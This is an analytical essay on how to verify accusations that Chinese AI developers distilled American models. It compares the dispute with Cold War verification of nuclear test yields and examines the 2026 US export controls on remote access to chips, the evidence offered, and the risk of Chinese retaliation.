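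The table shows how the correction changes the estimated size of a magnitude 6.2 test.

| Correction for the rock | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

Even the largest correction leaves the estimate above 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh preferred a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and thought that the local rock or small errors in the formula probably explained the remaining excess. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used a different calibration with a correction of 0.35 and measured surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock. They estimated that the six largest tests at the site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons.

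### Why the accusation lasted

The US government had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits seismic waves well, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

In 1977 an Air Force review panel agreed that a correction was needed but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This reduced false negatives but increased false positives. If the true bias was 0.35 and the government subtracted 0.20, a lawful 150-kiloton test would have looked like one of about 230 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the government repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the limit.

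Critics of the treaty thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it turned apparent violations of about 300 kilotons into lawful tests. The Alaskan explosion is good evidence against this charge, because the United States knew its true size and had no reason to understate it for Moscow's benefit. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

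The two sides also disagreed about random error. Officials said seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness warned Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine replied that a 300-kiloton test would have about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both measure that low about once in 1,600 times. A mistake about the rock is more serious, because it pushes every estimate in the same direction and taking more measurements does not remove it.

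Analysts could also apply the method to American tests. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit, as did about the same number of American tests. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that some measurements will always land above the limit if both countries test up to it.

In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and he gave this as his reason for calling a violation likely. Uncertainty about a measurement is a reason to measure better, but it does not make a violation more likely.

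Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty because they opposed a complete test ban. Both had a stake in the argument, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues hoped discussions of monitoring would slow progress towards a ban.

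### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987 American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva to help diplomats settle how to verify the treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they agreed to explode one nuclear device in each country, with both sides measuring each explosion on site. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

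The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which they lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments on the surface recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A larger explosion crushes it faster. The method was supposedly accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but a one-metre error in the distance could change the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

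In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. American officials said the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of method the Americans had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, within the limit. Given the margin of error, both readings are compatible with a test below 150 kilotons.

The Soviet test let scientists check the seismic method. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used Sykes's earlier calibration to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. If the true magnitude bias were 0.35 and they had corrected for only 0.20, their estimate would have been about 175 kilotons. They concluded that the result supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance.

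One explosion is a small sample, and the seismic estimate was uncertain by a factor of about 1.3. Later evidence pointed the same way. Russia announced the sizes of past Soviet tests in the early 1990s, and *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that a new formula for Semipalatinsk fits those figures remarkably well.

In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped reporting a "likely" violation and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests were too large. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty took effect that December. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits the experiment with making this possible, but relations between the two countries had also improved greatly. The public still had to rely partly on the governments. According to van der Vink and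 Paine, the United States refused to release the measured size of the Soviet test, although Moscow had agreed to publication.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A second American accusation, from the same period, proved true. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who was probably right about yellow rain, considered the Soviet explanation plausible.

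In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Meanwhile, defectors had described a large secret programme that the Soviet Union ran in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

So the government was correct in 1984 when it found that the Soviet Union was violating the convention, even though yellow rain was poor evidence for it. An official who knew about the secret programme had good reason to think a toxin attack more likely, but that did not make the yellow spots better evidence. Similarly, Moonshot's use of Claude's replies would make it more plausible that the company had also used Fable's, but would not show that it did.

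### Applying the lesson to AI training

Developers could run their own joint experiment. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each train several small models, some on a rival's answers and some without them, while the other's staff watched. Both sides would then test the finished models without knowing which were which. The tests would produce error rates that both could accept, including the false positive rate that outsiders currently lack. Universities might be able to start before governments agree, as the private American scientists did at Semipalatinsk.

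A better test could also settle older disputes. Seismic records from the 1970s still existed in 1988, so analysts could apply a better calibration to earlier nuclear tests. Anyone who saved K3's weights can likewise test them again when the methods improve. The Nevada result suggests that American models should take the same test, since it might flag some of them too.

The comparison with nuclear testing has limits. The size of an explosion is a single number that reveals little about the bomb's design, but training data can reveal a developer's methods. The two governments had also agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons, but they have no agreed rule on distillation. The rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same from one test to the next, while a developer can change how it rewrites a rival's answers. Error rates measured on small, openly trained models might therefore be too low for a large model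 whose developer was trying to hide something.

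## From accusation to export controls: the argument premise by premise

In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. By November the Commerce Department had restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The government published little of its evidence in between. The argument for acting against Chinese developers has five premises:

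1. Chinese developers extract the outputs of American models on a large scale.
2. Training on these outputs materially narrows the gap between Chinese and American models.
3. Controls on chips and on access to models would slow Chinese developers down.
4. The available evidence is strong enough to act on.
5. The gain outweighs the cost of Chinese retaliation.

The fullest public defence is Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It proposes three phases of penalties, starting with the Entity List and ending with full financial sanctions. The Entity List is the US list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

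Some measures can be justified without the whole argument. For example, officials can defend limits on chips by citing the military uses of AI, even if no Chinese developer ever copied another model's answers.

### What Washington did

On 23 April Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, about foreign entities "principally based in China". He described the campaigns as deliberate and coordinated, but Defense One (2026) noted that he named no company. According to MeriTalk, he wrote on X that the United States "has evidence", but he did not make it public. He announced mild measures. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that the government would share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

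A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

On 24 April the State Department sent a cable telling its embassies to raise the issue with other governments. The cable, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, was meant to warn of the risks of distilled models and "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", according to GMA Network's *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*.

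On 31 May the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed that sellers need a licence to export advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). The requirement dated from 2023, but exporters had asked whether it still applied. The guidance did not require existing data centres to stop using their chips.

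In July, Bessent threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. The other obvious penalty was an Entity List designation. As of early December, the Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot, DeepSeek or MiniMax, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have added them to the Entity List for distillation. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, but it was added for helping to modernise China's military.

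The government restricted all Chinese companies rather than penalising particular ones. Chinese companies could not freely buy advanced American chips, but until November they could rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. The Commerce Department had said in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

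The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exception. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Officials decide applications case by case. Recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

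The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the seller reports the sale.

Reports differ on when the rule took effect. On 16 November, the day officials released the text, the Associated Press wrote that the rule had taken effect immediately, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the text makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and that it was published there on 19 November. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027,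 to obtain a licence.

### Did the accusations cause the rule?

The rule's opening pages justify it by the danger that Chinese companies will use rented chips to train models with military uses, and do not rely on distillation. A bill to cover remote access had been before Congress since 2025. Huang's resignation from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, also put pressure on the Commerce Department to act.

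Some evidence connects the accusations to the rule. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions over K3. Thailand, where Moonshot allegedly used GB300s, is also one of the five countries. The accusations probably made the rule easier to adopt, but the government could have defended it without them.

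### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. The Commerce Department introduced this unit in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For one chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

If a chip has different scores for different number lengths, the highest counts. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and about 750 H100s reach the 12 million threshold. Blackwell chips score roughly 40,000 to 60,000, depending on the version, so 200 to 300 of them reach it, which is three or four of the racks that Moonshot's K3 runs best on.

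The table compares some known and estimated training jobs with the threshold.

| Job | Chips | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 pre-training | 2,048 H800s | 33 million | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 reinforcement learning | 512 H800s | 8 million | 0.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by DePue's estimate | 2,000–2,500 Blackwells | 80–100 million | 7 to 8 times |

Under the remote-access control, a Chinese developer could still rent 750 H100s without its provider needing a licence. Pre-training V3 on those chips would take about five months instead of 54 days, but R1's reinforcement learning could run as fast as it originally did.

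The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. Renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers might therefore be permitted. This would help more with reinforcement learning or several smaller experiments, which are easier to split across sites than pre-training.

### Extraction at scale

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Besides the companies' own disclosures, a House committee report published in April described how Chinese users kept their access after American companies tightened their controls. They used open-source "relay" tools, which intercept requests and send them to American models by other routes. ASIS International reported that programmers had copied and modified two such tools about 11,000 times. The relay operators' customers included Alibaba, Tencent and Tsinghua University. On the shopping site Taobao, top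 listings for Claude access showed 50,000 transactions.

Most of those transactions were probably for ordinary use. Someone who buys cheap access to Claude to write emails is breaking Anthropic's rules but is not training a model. The report therefore shows that people can get around access controls, but it gives much less evidence of how many of the replies became training data.

China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026) added in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the American agencies' advisory provided no evidence. Other Chinese critics mainly dispute the word "theft". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna also learned from the outputs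 of GPT models. This is a fair objection to the label, but it does not make the reported campaigns less likely to have happened.

### Whether extraction narrows the gap

The second premise is weaker. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, although the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. Distillation could help explain how Chinese developers stay so close with about a fifth of the American computing power, but so could rented chips, published research and better engineering. Just Security accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign adds.

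According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, Kratsios argued in his memorandum that distilled models can appear to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, but also that developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should not trust the results. These claims are in tension. If the models only look comparable, distillation has narrowed the real gap less than the test scores suggest, and if they are comparable, their foundations are less fragile than he claimed.

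The Fudan essay argues that distillation cannot explain Chinese progress because a model's answers do not reveal its design. DeepSeek developed its own efficient ways of handling long texts and could not have copied them from ChatGPT's replies. That is true, but a developer can design its own model and still take coding or reasoning skills from a rival's answers. The essay also predicts that the American crackdown could suddenly raise the cost of the late stages of training and leave a shortage of good synthetic data. Losing American models' outputs would have this effect only if they were useful to Chinese developers.

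### The reported delays

The best recent evidence comes from a Reuters story of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The new chip rule could delay the release to early 2027 or later.

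If the source is right, Z.AI was relying on outputs from American models for at least part of its training. People close to a company have little reason to invent such an embarrassing detail, so this is better evidence than another accusation from a competitor. But it comes from a single anonymous source, and "partly" could mean most of the delay or a few days of it. GLM-5.5 is also designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its predecessor, so it would be slow to train anyway.

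Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that week, using an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If so, Z.AI can make progress without a larger teacher model, though nobody outside the company can tell what GLM-5.4 was trained on.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This estimate doesn't show how much Moonshot depends on Claude's answers. If the time between releases depended only on computing power, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power was abroad. Half is plausible for one company, since ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese developers as a whole get a little over a third of their computing power from rented foreign chips.

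The delay would also increase Moonshot's average lag behind American models. If Moonshot releases a new model every six months, its latest model is on average three months old. If it released one once a year, the average age would be six months. So even if each new model were as close to the American frontier at release as before, the average lag would grow by about three months.

A better test of dependence would compare developers over the next year. If safeguards are the main problem, the companies that distilled most should fall behind first. A clean comparison group would be hard to find. Tencent, for example, is not among the six companies in the agencies' advisory, and Chen and Li report that one of its models topped a global usage ranking in September. But the House committee listed Tencent among the relay operators' customers.

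### Whether controls would slow Chinese developers

Chip controls and access controls affect different parts of training. Limits on chips mainly slow pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning, and barely affect fine-tuning on a rival's answers. At V3's efficiency, 750 H100s, which fall within the new threshold, would need about four hours to make one training pass over all 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

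A chip shortage could even make distillation more attractive, because copying a skill from another model takes less compute than developing it independently. But a developer that cannot pre-train a large model has less to gain from training on a rival's answers.

Access controls affect distillation more directly, but their record is mixed. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours. If Reuters' source about GLM-5.5 is right, the safeguards have since improved.

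A company on the Entity List can still rent foreign chips, and Just Security cites research showing that listed companies have created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The new November rule partly addresses this weakness by covering any company whose ultimate parent is in China, including new subsidiaries. But the data centre must identify its customer's parent, which will be hard when the customer goes through a reseller.

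The rule may already be reducing demand. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell about 7% in the weeks after the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, according to an index cited by The Business Times. The newspaper also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price could have fallen for other reasons, so this is weak evidence.

### The case for acting without public proof

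Officials have three main reasons to act on evidence without publishing it. The first is to protect their sources. If the government revealed how it knew about GB300 servers in Thailand, it might lose the source, and Moonshot would know which supplier or employee to avoid.

Waiting for proof can also delay a response too long. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so it would release about two more during a year-long investigation. In the Megaspeed case, the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The criminal investigation was still running in November 2026, when Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Lack of proof may not have been the only cause of the delay, though. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

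Finally, a mistaken restriction may do little harm, since refusing a licence is not a criminal conviction and no foreign company has a right to buy American chips. The legal standard reflects this. According to Just Security, officials can add a company to the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens US interests.

How sure officials should be depends on the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let *B* be the benefit of restricting a guilty company, *C* the harm of restricting an innocent one, and *p* the probability of guilt. Acting is worthwhile when:

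p > C / (B + C)

If the harm of acting on a false claim is a quarter of the benefit of acting on a true one, officials should act at any probability above 20%. If the harm is three times the benefit, they need to be 75% sure. The public evidence that K3 learned from some Claude model would justify action at the 20% threshold, but the evidence that it learned from Fable may not meet the 75% threshold.

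This reasoning makes sense for sharing warnings with American developers, where a mistake does little harm. A mistake would do more harm with blocking sanctions, which could cut a company off from banks and foreign suppliers and cause trouble for its customers. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Some of these start-ups presumably depend on those models.

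### The case against

A penalty based on private evidence can hit the wrong company, or the right company for the wrong reason. The dates in the September advisory suggest that the agencies can make mistakes, and an accused company that sees no details cannot correct them. Mistakes on the Entity List are also hard to undo, because the committee that runs it can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

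The courts offer an accused company little help either. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, sued in 2021 after the Defense Department called it a Chinese military company. The judge blocked the designation because the evidence was thin, and the department dropped it. Moonshot would have a much harder time challenging an Entity List decision, because Congress has exempted those decisions from most of the ordinary rules that let courts review an agency's reasoning. Sanctions are a middle option, because the government can show a judge classified evidence in private. This would not satisfy Beijing, but somebody outside the agencies would have examined the evidence.

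Much of the evidence also comes from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. According to the Fudan essay, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This should help them catch more campaigns, but it makes their findings less independent of one another.

The government may also lose credibility. The State Department's cable asked diplomats to persuade other governments, many of which cannot check the claims and may use Chinese models. The yellow rain case suggests that a government finds it hard to withdraw a charge after staking its reputation on it, even when the evidence weakens.

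Just Security's own proposal has this problem. It recommends lifting penalties if companies make "verifiable commitments" to stop distillation campaigns. A company could perhaps show that it had closed its fraudulent accounts, but it could not easily show that it had stopped buying Claude's answers from resellers. Without a way to verify compliance, the penalties might never end.

### Retaliation and talks

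China has repeatedly threatened to respond. In September its Commerce Ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. On 17 November, the day after the chip rule's release, it again warned of countermeasures without specifying any, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

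Beijing has little to gain from punishing American AI developers, which do almost no business in China. Its strongest leverage is rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Just Security notes that the United States has almost no capacity to separate the heavier ones.

On 30 September 2025, the US Commerce Department published a rule extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a company already on a restricted list. Nine days later, China retaliated with sweeping new controls on rare earths, though it had other grievances too. The two governments soon agreed a truce, and Washington suspended its rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so the retaliation delayed an American export control by at least a year.

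Supporters of the new rule could reply that giving in to such threats would let Beijing veto any control. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule shows America is "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes". The benefit is probably real, since Moonshot expects to slow down if it loses its overseas chips. Whether it outweighs the harm depends mostly on how China responds, which nobody can yet judge. Malaysia and the other listed countries will also bear some of the harm, although nobody accused their governments of distilling anything.

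The two governments are still talking. Trump left for Asia on the day officials released the rule, and expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. He described the relationship as "very good". The governments have not yet announced an agreement on how to check claims about training. Without one, accusations about AI are one issue among several for the leaders, alongside trade, minerals and chip sales, and either side can use them as bargaining tools.

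### How an untestable charge escalates

Chinese developers deny distilling American models, but their denials are almost no evidence of innocence because a guilty company would deny it too. If the company is innocent, Beijing is likely to see the charge as a pretext and retaliate, and Washington may then read the retaliation as further proof of hostility. This could happen even if both governments act in good faith throughout.

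Xiao Qian, a Chinese security scholar, similarly wrote of the House committee's report that such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not", ASIS International reported.

Penalties that do not depend on guilt also fail to deter. A company's incentive to stop distilling is roughly:

deterrent = penalty × (chance of penalty if it distils − chance of penalty if it doesn't)

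Suppose a company expects an 80% chance of punishment if it distils and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Distilling then raises its expected penalty by only a fifth of the full penalty. The November rule covers every Chinese-headquartered company, whatever it trained on, so it doesn't deter distillation, though it may be a good way to limit Chinese computing power.

A cheap way to rebut an accusation would change this. Suppose a neutral examiner could test a developer's records at low cost, 90% of innocent companies volunteered, and 95% of those passed. About 86% of innocent companies would then have a clean result. Suppose 10% of guilty companies also got one. An official who was 50% sure that a company was guilty would become about 10% sure after seeing a clean result, and about 86% sure if the company didn't have one.

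If the test were so expensive or intrusive that only 10% of innocent companies volunteered and 1% of guilty ones got a clean result, the absence of a clean result would raise the probability of guilt only to about 52%, because most innocent companies would refuse too.

For an innocent developer, the main drawback of a test is that it would expose its training methods. A test that kept those methods confidential would also put pressure on the accuser. If Moonshot offered to take such a test and Washington refused to accept any result, other governments would have reason to doubt that the accusation was really about distillation.
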